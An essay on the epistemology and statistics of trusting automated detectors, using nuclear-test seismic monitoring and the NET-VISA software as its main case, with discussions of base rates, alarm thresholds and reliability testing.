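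### Track records

Goldman suspects that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. To use it, she has to know which of the expert's past answers were right. Goldman argues that she can, because statements that only experts can judge at first can become checkable by anyone later. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see the answer. Similarly, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell when it is working again.

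Software is well suited to this kind of check. Developers can freeze a version, run it over decades of stored recordings, and compare it with a rival program on the same events. No analyst could review that many recordings, and even if she could, she would remember some of the answers.

Anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens, but an official can't often confirm what caused an underground shock. A government may announce its test, or a defector may expose it. For most events, though, the ground truth is the analysts' own bulletin, so the official is still taking an expert's word.

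A second difficulty is that a good track record is weaker evidence of skill when the detector has few possible answers. Goldman points out that a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines is unlikely to keep finding the right one by luck. But a long run of correct answers from a program that chooses only between "earthquake" and "explosion" may show no more skill than labelling every event "not a nuclear test" would.

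O'Neill argues that people who can't judge expert work directly need proxy evidence that they can assess. A record meets that need only if the layperson can check something about how it was produced. The official cannot recompute the software's score, but she can find out whether the developers fixed the software before they saw the test events, whether somebody else held the answers, and whether the published results include the failures. These checks are more useful to her than the software's code, although a careful operator can fail them by being secretive and a clever operator can pass them with a poor detector.

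### An instrument that issues verdicts

So far the official has treated the software as a strange witness. She could instead treat it as a measuring instrument, and philosophers have thought that believing an instrument is different from believing a witness.

Ernest Sosa defines testimony broadly, as a statement of someone's thoughts or beliefs. A thermometer makes no such statement, since it has no thoughts to express. Sanford Goldberg points out that when you take a colleague's word, you depend on how well she formed her belief and can fault her if she formed it badly. You can't fault a slow clock in this way, because it is defective but hasn't been careless with the evidence.

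This difference affects whether we believe by default. Tyler Burge, whom Goldman discusses, holds that people are entitled to accept what others present as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason for doubt. In Goldman's example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while somebody describes the passing traffic. You then open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, which gives you a reason to doubt him. Nobody would trust an unlabelled gauge found in a drawer, even provisionally. A sensible person would first find out what it measures and test it against something known.

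A detector that prints "explosion" is an instrument, although its output reads like testimony. No one holds a belief that the word expresses, so the clarity of the statement is not in itself a reason to trust it. The output should be assessed in the same way as a gauge reading. The reviewed bulletin, however, is testimony, because people examined the events and an organisation put its name to the result. The organisation's claim that the software passed its tests is also testimony.

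This division works well for a seismometer, because some engineer understands it and can vouch for it. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that the division fails for AI programs that nobody fully understands. On a widely accepted view, scientists have to trust their colleagues because they can't check most of their work. On this view, only those who can answer for what they do are fit to be trusted. Scientists now depend on opaque programs to a similar extent, but a program can't answer for what it does. In Vienna, an engineer can still vouch for how the organisation tested a program, but not for every step the program took to reach a particular verdict.

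### Can a good record replace understanding?

The dispute about such programs usually starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person if she doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether to believe its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, distinguish two obstacles to knowing these steps. The steps may go by too fast for her to see, or she may see them but not have time to check them all. For most scientific computing, no human could overcome both obstacles.

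Machine learning makes opacity worse. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* explains that a model that has learned from data contains no explicit representation of physical quantities and has too many adjustable weights for anyone to tell easily which patterns it uses. The experts who called Tomuta's program "not physical" had a similar worry.

Durán and Formanek argue that we can be justified in believing a computer's result without following the steps. They adapt Goldman's older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine gives no reason to expect another. Their version, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it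 results from a reliable computer simulation. Durán has since extended the theory to a broader range of algorithms.

They also add a condition that Goldman's theory lacked, because they think scientists should have to give reasons for calling a process reliable. They suggest four sources of such reasons:

- Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
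- Robustness analysis looks for results that persist across differently built models. Durán and Formanek's example is a pair of epidemic simulations of Italy that agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one predicted that 5–10% more of the population would fall ill.
- A history of successes and failures shows how well similar techniques have worked before.
- Expert knowledge guides the choice of assumptions and sets the range of results that people should expect.

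Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself, and mathematical checks a stronger one. But they concede that climate scientists have to rely more on expert knowledge because data for validation are scarce. Data on nuclear explosions are scarcer still. The official had hoped the record would replace the judgement of human experts, but under computational reliabilism she still has to rely on them for the detector's most important verdicts.

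Some medical ethicists defend opaque machines by pointing out that doctors often don't know why their treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations can also mislead doctors. A plausible theory about how breast cancer recurs led surgeons to remove far more tissue than necessary, until clinical trials showed it was false. On this view, refusing an accurate program because nobody can explain it leads to avoidable deaths, and the right safeguard is to test the program carefully and use it only for the task it was tested on.

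This is a good argument about medicine but a weaker one about seismology. The ethicists accept that explanations deserve more weight in a field like structural engineering, where people know the causes well. Seismologists know a fair amount about why explosions produce large P-waves and small S-waves, so they have some idea what to expect from an explosion in a kind of rock where nobody has yet tested a bomb. A record compiled elsewhere can't give them this unless something connects the old cases with the new one.

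### Cases outside the record

Critics of relying on records can point to many examples of that missing connection. In one well-known case, a neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die better than simpler models did, but it ranked asthmatics as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking matched the hospital's data because doctors had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the same ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have sent its most vulnerable patients back to the ward.

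The first Ariane 5 rocket failed for a related reason. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes how engineers reused navigation software from Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the 16-bit number the software tried to store it in, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. The software had worked on Ariane 4, but that rocket flew differently.

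Durán tells the story because it supports an objection from Humphreys, who argued that a single serious enough error can make it wrong to call an algorithm reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. Durán imagines a face-recognition program that has never made a mistake until it places an innocent person at a crime scene. Forensic experts may reasonably keep using the program while DNA evidence can correct it, but the mistake matters much more once the program's result can decide the case. Test monitoring differs from missile warning in the same way, because analysts can correct the monitoring software.

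He replies that such errors happen when one of the grounds for calling the algorithm reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, formal verification of the software reused in Ariane 5 would have exposed the problem. He therefore wants conditions under which people should suspend, revise or override their judgement that an algorithm is reliable, so that they can do so before a disaster happens.

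This rescues computational reliabilism by requiring more than a good record. It also works best where someone can say in advance which differences matter. Engineers could have compared the flight paths of the two rockets. But if a program has learned its own patterns, nobody may know that a change of rock or a new type of station matters until the program makes a mistake.

Alvarado (2024) raises problems for the theory in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*. Schmidt and Blatt agree with him that people need some basic information about how a system works to know where errors might come from. They also argue, against Durán and Formanek, that the whole process leading to a person's belief has to be reliable, including how she interprets the screen. If the robot's display labels an object "door, 100%", a developer will allow for the system's limits, but a new user may take the figure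 literally.

The robot's radiation map, for example, handles radiation from solid objects, so an officer in a laboratory with contaminated air has to know not to rely on it. Similarly, the Vienna bulletin could be reliable for a state with seismologists but unreliable for one that reads an empty list as proof that nothing happened.

Schmidt and Blatt add that the required success rate rises with the moral stakes. They borrow the example of a man who remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays. His memory is good enough if a mistake would cost him a small fine, but not if it would ruin him. Likewise, a rate of correct verdicts that justifies asking an analyst to look again at a shock wouldn't justify accusing a state of breaking the treaty.

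### Noticing that a case is new

A good analyst may also recognize when a signal fits nothing she knows, say that she can't classify it, and ask a colleague who has worked in that region. This skill helps with signals her track record doesn't cover, but a table of her past verdicts would not show it. If the table counts only her answers, it omits her refusals, and if it counts refusals as failures, she can score worse than a colleague who guessed "earthquake" every time.

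A classifier with only two possible outputs must assign one of them to every signal, whether it comes from an earthquake, a bomb, a collapsing mine or a fault in the station's own electronics. Developers can add a third output for signals that differ too much from those the program was trained on. But they have to choose how to measure the difference, and a signal that is new in an important way may still look ordinary by that measure.

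The screening program in Vienna already gives no result for many events, but only because they fall outside limits on size and data that people set in advance. A large, well-recorded event could pass all these checks even if it were unlike anything in the bulletin.

Developers could test for this skill by withholding a whole type of event, such as mine collapses, from the program's training data and then counting how often it flags those events as unfamiliar. This would give the official a more useful record, although it would cover only the surprises that somebody had thought to test. Analysts should take the same test, because someone who has classified thousands of earthquakes may mistake an unfamiliar event for another earthquake, even though people often assume that an experienced human would notice something strange.

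## How reliable must a detector be when the event is rare?

A detector that correctly classifies 999 of every thousand ordinary events will still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm if the event it looks for is much rarer than one in a thousand.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network records 100 candidate events a day, or 36,500 a year, and that one secret nuclear test takes place every ten years. The detector catches 95% of tests and flags 0.1% of all other events. In an average year it raises about 36.5 false alarms and 0.095 true ones (95% of a tenth of a test). About one in 385 of its alarms is real, or 0.26%.

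### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the corresponding figure for any detector:

P(test | alarm) = P(test) × P(alarm | test) / [P(test) × P(alarm | test) + P(no test) × P(alarm | no test)]

The numerator is the share of all events that are tests and set off the alarm. The denominator adds the events that set it off without being tests. If we write out P(no test | alarm) in the same way and divide one by the other, the denominators cancel, which leaves a simpler rule about odds:

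odds of a test after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P(alarm | test) / P(alarm | no test)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely a test is to set off the alarm than another event is. Here it is 0.95 / 0.001, or 950. The odds of a test were 1 to 365,000 before the alarm, so afterwards they are 950 to 365,000, or about 1 to 384. The alarm is strong evidence of a test, but tests are so rare that a false alarm is still far more likely.

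Catching every test would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.26% to 0.27%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to about 2.5%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could falsely flag only about one ordinary event in 384,000.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reaches the same conclusion about software that detects break-ins on a computer network. His imaginary network produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records. Even a program that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. But if it caught every intrusion with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and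 Axelsson expects that nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

Nobody knows the real base rate of secret tests. If the invented network faced one test a century instead of one a decade, only 0.026% of its alarms would be real, although the detector would be no worse. The base rate also varies between places. Suppose half of all secret tests would happen in a region that produces 1% of the events. At one test a decade, an alarm from that region would have about an 11% chance of being real. Two governments that disagreed about who was likely to test could therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarm.

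### A second check

The usual remedy for false alarms is to check each alarm again. Suppose the second check has the same rates as the first and makes its errors independently. It then passes 95% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones. That leaves about 0.09 true alarms and 0.04 false ones a year, so about 71% of the alarms that pass both checks are real. The two likelihood ratios multiply to 902,500, which outweighs the odds of 365,000 to one against a real event.

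The improvement from a second check depends almost entirely on whether its errors are independent of the first check's. If a tenth of the first check's false alarms also trigger the second, about 3.65 false alarms a year remain, and only 2.4% of the remaining alarms are real.

| Share of the first check's false alarms that also fool the second | False alarms left per year | Share of alarms that are real |
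|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 0.0365 | 71% |
| 1% | 0.365 | 20% |
| 10% | 3.65 | 2.4% |
| 100% (an exact copy) | 36.5 | 0.26% |

Programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of seven inputs in 10,000, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, according to Butler and Finelli in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

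Separately written programs may fail on the same input because programmers make similar mistakes. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives another explanation, which holds even if the teams share nothing. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure suggests that the input is hard and that the next program may fail on it too. For this reason, two seismic programs could both misclassify a shallow earthquake with unusually weak S-waves.

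An operator can find out how often two checks share false alarms because false alarms are common. In the invented network, three or four false alarms a year would pass both checks if the checks shared a tenth of their errors, but only one every 27 years would if their errors were independent. A year or two of normal operation would nearly always be enough to tell which was true.

Shared misses are much harder to measure. Having the second check examine every event for tests the first had missed would raise the share of tests caught from 95% to 99.75% if the two checks' misses were independent, but would leave it at 95% if both missed the same small tests. With one test a decade, an operator would not see enough tests in a lifetime to tell which was the case.

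Butler and Finelli describe a similar problem in testing software. Suppose each of several programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, engineers could test the programs for a century and would probably never see two fail together. They might then assume that the failures are independent and conclude that the system is about a thousand times more reliable than it is.

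### Where to set the alarm threshold

The best alarm threshold depends on the odds and on what the errors cost.

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence about one event, that it was a test. Let F be the cost of a false alarm compared with correctly staying silent, and M the cost of a miss compared with correctly raising the alarm. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. The alarm is therefore the better choice when p / (1 − p) is greater than F / M. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, p / (1 − p) is the likelihood ratio of the evidence divided by the odds against the event, so the rule becomes:

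raise the alarm when the likelihood ratio > odds against the event × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, trace this formula to work on electronic signals by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. They found few attempts to evaluate ways of choosing a threshold, although they thought the potential gain was large. They add that a detector can have several thresholds, each for a different action.

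The table applies the rule to two actions in test monitoring and two in attack warning. The odds for test monitoring come from the example above. For attack warning, suppose that a system examines 10,000 heat sources a year and that a real attack comes once a century. The cost ratios are also invented.

| Action | Odds against the event | Cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed |
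|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an analyst to look again | 365,000 to 1 | 1/100,000 | 3.65 |
| Accuse a state of testing | 365,000 to 1 | 1 | 365,000 |
| Put forces on alert | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |
| Launch before the missiles land | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

A test-monitoring program should have a low threshold because its alarms only take up an analyst's time. The detector in the example has a likelihood ratio of 950, which is well above that threshold but far too low to justify an accusation. Two independent checks with a combined ratio of 902,500 would be enough to justify one.

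Even those two checks would not justify a launch. The table also assumes that launching on a false alarm is no worse than failing to launch during a real attack. If a false alarm would start a nuclear war that nobody had planned, or if the country could still retaliate after the missiles landed, the evidence would have to be even stronger. A warning system should therefore have a much higher threshold for advising a launch than for alerting forces. The regional doctrine of accepting false warnings to gain time makes sense only if the alarms lead to nothing worse than an alert.

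In a crisis, the rule can also lower the threshold for acting. If officials believe an attack is ten times as likely as usual, they should act on evidence that is ten times weaker. That is correct if their belief is correct. But if they overestimate the risk because they are frightened, ordinary sensor noise will be more likely to reach the lower threshold.

The philosopher Richard Rudner also argued, in 1953, that the evidence we require should depend on how serious a mistake would be, and that scientists therefore can't avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. We want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, observe that philosophers who followed Rudner mostly discussed error rates and paid little attention to base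 rates. The formula requires both, so even a government that considers a miss a thousand times worse than a false alarm can't choose a threshold until it estimates how often tests occur.

Kaivanto and Steel also use the formula in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse a miss is taken to be than a false alarm. If an operator discards everything with a likelihood ratio below 365 and accepts prior odds of 365,000 to one against the event, the threshold implies that a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. Perhaps nobody chose that figure, and an engineer set the threshold to keep the workload manageable. Member states could still use the calculation to consider whether they want that figure.

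Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject anything, and should just report probabilities and let others decide. Vienna partly follows this advice by leaving the final judgement to the member states. But software that handles a hundred or more events a day has to drop some of them before any government sees them, which requires a threshold.

### What a clean record proves

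The calculations so far assume that somebody knows the detector's error rates. When errors are rare, the only evidence about those rates may be that no error has happened yet.

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. When no failures are observed, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because at any higher failure rate, n trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n.

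Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. If a surgeon performs n operations without a complication, the true complication rate is probably below 3/n. The rule works well when n is more than 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications has shown only that the rate is probably below 3%.

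If a warning system has gone thirty years without a serious false alarm, the rule excludes only false-alarm rates above about one every ten years. A system that averaged one every twenty years would have a better than one-in-five chance of a record that good. Real systems have not had such clean records. The rule also assumes that the system stayed the same throughout, so strictly speaking, the count starts again after each software change.

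A detector's miss rate can be measured only when there are explosions to detect, and there have been at most eleven nuclear explosions since 1996. At 95% confidence, a detector that caught all eleven could still have a miss rate of up to 24%. Showing with the same confidence that it catches at least 95% of explosions would take 59 explosions without a miss, or about 160 years at the same pace.

False alarms are easier to test because ordinary events are plentiful. If developers ran a fixed version of a program over the 1,270,000 events on Vienna's automatic lists and it flagged only the known tests, they could put its false alarm rate below about one in 420,000. At that limit, half the alarms in the invented network would be real. The developers would have to assume that the archive contained no undiscovered tests and that future events would resemble past ones.

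The 3/n bound can mislead anyone who puts it into Bayes' rule as if it were the error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discovered this through Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder, and the test detects nearly all cases.

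If the test's false-positive rate was zero, as in the record so far, Casey certainly had the disorder. If the rate was 3 in 13,000, the chance that Casey had it was only about 2%. Winkler and his colleagues combined the record with what medical experts already knew about the test, estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000, and calculated a chance of about 5%.

The 3/n bound is meant to be cautious, but in this case it made the positive result easier to dismiss. It would do the same to the first alarm from a warning system that had never raised one. An official who assumed the highest false alarm rate consistent with the record would give the alarm too little weight, while one who assumed a rate of zero because there had been no false alarms would give it far too much. Winkler and colleagues recommend using everything known about the rate, including how uncertain it is, but they admit that when no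 failures have been observed, the answer depends heavily on prior beliefs.

### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

In attack warning, even a very low failure rate may be too high. Suppose a government wants a false warning of attack to reach its leader no more than once in a thousand years. By the 3/n rule, it would need 3,000 years without a false warning to show that the system met that standard. One failure in a thousand years is about one in nine million hours, just short of what Butler and Finelli call ultrareliability, which begins at one in ten million hours.

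Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, but they show only when certain inputs arrive, and nobody can predict when. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, one copy failing at that rate would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would still take 114 years to produce one.

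Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough, because bugs that cause frequent failures appear early and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

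Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' rule to show that if engineers know only that a program has run for some time without failing, it has a 50:50 chance of running at least as long again before it fails. After a thousand hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for at least another thousand. If the engineers want an even chance of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, they must already be almost convinced before testing that the program is that reliable.

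That belief would have to come from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found each source of it too weak. If the same development method has produced ten successful programs out of ten, and we know nothing else, the next one has an 11/12 chance of succeeding. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the world wrongly. Combining the sources helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that some systems need.

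Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in a test. Such a system may get through many years' worth of inputs in a short time. They exclude these systems from their argument because they are not usually real-time, but a seismic program that replays old recordings is close to this case. They warn that somebody still has to determine whether each answer was correct.

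Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the tests were now limited by how reliably their answers could be judged right or wrong. For Vienna, the answers would usually be judged against the analysts' own bulletin, and faster computers would not correct its mistakes.

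They also reported two opposite reactions to their argument. Some engineers thought that putting probabilities on design faults at all was a waste of effort and an invitation to self-deception. Others concluded that, since nobody could prove the numbers, regulators were right to certify software by checking that its makers had followed good practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

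Littlewood and Strigini answered that a calculation showing how little anyone knows is useful for that reason. In their view, good practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, which is different from evidence that it fails at some very low rate. That distinction helps with a simple program that passes on a warning message, because such a program could be perfect. It helps less with a classifier, because even flawless code will make mistakes if some earthquakes and explosions produce the same measurements.

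They denied setting a fixed limit on what testing can prove, although others often said they had. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how confident people want to be. A simple protection system for a reactor is easier to vouch for than a network of air traffic computers.

In 1993 they had also suggested avoiding the need for extremely reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power stations, for instance, forbade designers to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further protection had to come from separate systems. In Vienna, analysts provide that protection. For attack warning, a government could provide it by never planning to launch before the missiles land. A false alarm would then cause only an alert, and if the government could tolerate one every ten years, thirty years without one would be enough evidence that the detector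 was good enough.

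## How can anyone tell that a nuclear-test detector is competent?

The data centre in Vienna has been working on this question since 2009 for one program, NET-VISA, the event-building software whose reception Elena Tomuta described in 2018. In March 2009 a workshop considered what machine learning could do for the centre's data processing. Stuart Russell and Nimar Arora of the University of California, Berkeley, then began to develop NET-VISA.

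NET-VISA works out which signals came from the same event, and where and when that event happened. It does not judge whether the event was an explosion. If it fails to group an explosion's signals into an event, an analyst may still notice them, but the screening program can only consider events that are already listed. A competent program of this kind therefore has to handle earthquakes well enough to save the analysts time, without missing the rare event that the network was built to find.

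### From signals to a list of events

The centre's software searches a seismic station's recording by comparing the signal's average strength over a short window with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the short-term average jumps. It also measures the wave's slowness, which depends on how steeply the wave came up through the ground and so roughly indicates how far away it started.

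The automatic lists at one, four and six hours use different data. The first uses the primary seismic stations, which transmit all the time, and the underwater stations. The software uses that list to decide which recordings to request from the auxiliary seismic stations. The four-hour list adds those recordings and the signals from infrasound stations, which come later because sound travels slowly through air. The six-hour list adds whatever else arrived late. The software requests no extra data for an event that is missing from the early lists, so the event is more likely to be missing from the later ones too.

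Analysts review the six-hour list and then check further candidates from a scanning tool. They save all the events they believe are real to a full list. An event enters the official reviewed bulletin only if at least three primary stations recorded it and the combined weight of its measurements is high enough.

Global Association is a program from the 1990s that the centre has run since 2001 with only minor changes. It decides which detections belong together by searching a grid of cells covering the Earth. For each cell, it looks for a detection that could be the first wave from an event there, then adds detections from other stations if their time, direction, slowness and strength fit the same source. One set of detections may fit several neighbouring cells, so the search produces many overlapping candidates. The program uses seismological rules to choose among them, but the rules have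 many settings, and engineers find them slow and difficult to tune.

### NET-VISA's probability model

NET-VISA starts from a model of how events produce detections and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards. It looks for the list of events that makes this quantity as large as possible:

P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The first factor on the right describes how often events of each size happen in each place. The second covers everything that may happen to a signal on its way into the database, including the chance that a station detects a wave of a given strength, the rate at which the station produces false detections, and the chance that a detection is only the coda, the trailing echo of an earlier wave. A station that recorded nothing also counts as evidence, whereas conventional location methods use only the stations that detected the event.

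Most of these probabilities come from the analysts' work. NET-VISA compares past measurements at each station with the values physics predicts for the events on the analysts' full list. It describes the differences with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak but allows for occasional large errors. In the version the centre put into operation, the software relearned most of the seismic probabilities every week from the latest 60 days of data.

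There are far too many possible lists of events to compare them all, so NET-VISA improves one list step by step, using four kinds of move.

1. A birth move treats a detection as the first wave from an unknown event and proposes events that could have caused it.
2. An improve-arrival move assigns each detection to the event that explains it best, which may mean taking it away from another event.
3. An improve-event move tries 100 random variations on an event, within 2 degrees of latitude and longitude, 100 km of depth, 2 units of magnitude and 5 seconds, and keeps the best. The software alternates between this move and the previous one.
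4. A death move deletes any event whose score is below one.

The score is the ratio of two hypotheses about the same detections:

score = P(the event happened and caused these detections) / P(there was no event, and they were noise or coda)

Suppose the odds are 1 to 100,000 that an event happened in a certain area within a certain few seconds, and each detection with the right timing and direction is 100 times more likely if the event happened than if it didn't. (These numbers are invented.) Three such detections multiply the odds by a million, so the event scores 10 and stays on the list. If a nearby station that had a 90% chance of detecting the event recorded nothing, the score drops to 1, which is borderline.

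Now suppose the area has almost no history of earthquakes and the starting odds are 1 to 10 million. The same three detections give a score of 0.1, and the software deletes the event. A fourth matching detection would restore it.

### What the tests found

In a small first test, analysts reviewed a NET-VISA list of events alongside the standard one for 27 hours of data. NET-VISA missed fewer events and attached more stations to the events it built. Developers then simulated the whole automatic chain on data from 2013. NET-VISA built 62,487 events and Global Association built 54,327, while the analysts' full list for the year had 42,782.

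In July 2017 the centre began running NET-VISA in parallel with Global Association. Since January 2018 all analysts have reviewed Global Association's list first and then used a button to call up the extra events that NET-VISA proposes. The early parallel lists used only primary seismic stations, and the centre added the other station types in June 2018.

The centre's two main measures are overlap, the share of events in a reference bulletin that the software also found, and inconsistency, the share of the software's own events that are not in that bulletin. From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's overlap with the reviewed bulletin was 86%, against 70% for Global Association. It therefore missed 14% of the events instead of 30%, about 55% fewer. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017), whose second author is one of NET-VISA's developers, claims a similar reduction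 of 60%. Inconsistency was 53% for NET-VISA and 56% for Global Association. The inconsistency figures overstate the number of false events because the reviewed bulletin leaves out real events that too few stations recorded.

The effect on the analysts' output was smaller. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared the 1,200 days after analysts began using the extra events with two earlier periods of the same length. The analysts' full list grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day, and they added 17.9% more events by scanning. More seismic activity could also have caused these increases, but Global Association's list shrank slightly in the later years, which the staff attributed to fewer earthquakes. They recommended making NET-VISA's list the analysts' starting point.

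One would expect a modest gain in the final bulletin, since careful analysts were already correcting the old program's misses. The better starting list mostly saves them work. It would matter more to anyone who had to act on the automatic lists before the analysts finished.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores treat the analysts' bulletin as ground truth, but analysts also miss events. In one trial, two analysts checked 116 extra events that NET-VISA had found in three days of data their colleagues had already reviewed. They accepted 42 as real, and six of those qualified for the reviewed bulletin. Before the trial, an ordinary inconsistency score would have counted all 116 as the software's mistakes.

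The bulletin is also a biased standard for comparing the two programs. Analysts begin with Global Association's list, so they are more likely to notice a doubtful event if it is on that list. Since 2018 they have also added events from NET-VISA, so the bulletin used for scoring NET-VISA in 2018–19 included some events that NET-VISA had found.

Independently confirmed events provide a better test. In *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019) used 292 events from 2013 that the International Seismological Centre had published as ground truth, with locations accurate to within 5 km. NET-VISA found 135 of them, the analysts 126 and Global Association 99. NET-VISA found 22 that the analysts missed, and missed 13 that they found. It located events much less accurately than the analysts did, with an average error of 98 km compared with their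 21 km. Global Association's average error was 81 km. The test counted a match anywhere within 5 degrees of latitude, or about 550 km, so one or two of the matches may be coincidences.

Moore and Russell used a more demanding answer key to test SIGVISA, an experimental successor that works from the recorded waves instead of a list of detections. They compared each system with a catalogue from much denser networks in the western United States, using two weeks in 2008 just after a magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Wells, Nevada. The table shows how the choice of answer key affects the measured performance of the two older programs.

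| Answer key | Found by Global Association | Found by NET-VISA | Found by the analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed bulletin, July 2018 to July 2019 | 70% | 86% | They wrote it |
| 292 independently located events, 2013 | 34% | 46% | 43% |
| Dense networks, western United States, two weeks in 2008 | 6.4% | 7.3% | 9% |

NET-VISA missed about 55% fewer events than Global Association by the first key, about 19% fewer by the second, and about 1% fewer by the third. The third key is not a fair standard of competence either, since most of its events were small aftershocks, many of them probably undetectable by the Vienna network's few stations in the region. But a claim of "60% fewer missed events" means little unless it specifies which set of events was used to count the misses.

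SIGVISA found 19.3% of the events in the catalogue at a setting where 51% of the events it reported were real, the same proportion as for Global Association. At its most sensitive setting, it found 33%, but only 14% of the events it reported were real. Processing the two weeks of data took 48 hours on 840 processor cores, and SIGVISA remained a research project.

Even the dense networks missed some events. Two of SIGVISA's supposedly false events had waveforms that closely matched the model's predictions, and Moore and Russell think one was a mining explosion at the Black Thunder Mine in Wyoming and the other a small earthquake in California. Every reference list has gaps, so an evaluator should have people examine a sample of the software's "false" events before counting them as errors.

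Another difficulty will grow once analysts start from NET-VISA's list, because the list will influence the decisions the software learns from. If the software tends to miss a certain kind of weak event and analysts find few of these events on their own, the next round of training data will contain few of them too. A good overlap score couldn't reveal this, because the answer key would be missing the same events. The operator could guard against it by having some analysts search a random sample of days without seeing any automatic list.

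### Few explosions to learn from

The bias towards natural events that Tomuta discussed matters most for the part of the model that covers location. If that part were based only on past earthquakes, it would give almost no probability to an explosion in a quiet region. The developers therefore based it partly on past earthquakes and spread the remaining probability evenly over the globe, so that no place has a probability of zero.

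NET-VISA's score for an event depends partly on how expected its location is. When asked about this during the evaluation, the developers pointed to North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, which NET-VISA found in the simulated run. The test's total score was 821.5, including a logarithmic location score of −12.7. Location scores in that run ranged only from −4.4 for the most expected place to −23.8 for the least, so an unusual location made almost no difference to an event with so much evidence behind it.

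That is good evidence about large explosions but weaker evidence about small ones. An event that only three or four stations detect has a much lower score, so a penalty for being where earthquakes are rare might delete it. In the invented example above, the same three detections were enough in an earthquake zone but not in a quiet area. A state that wanted to hide a test would have reasons to keep it small, and if it also chose a quiet area, the event would have both a low score and the location penalty.

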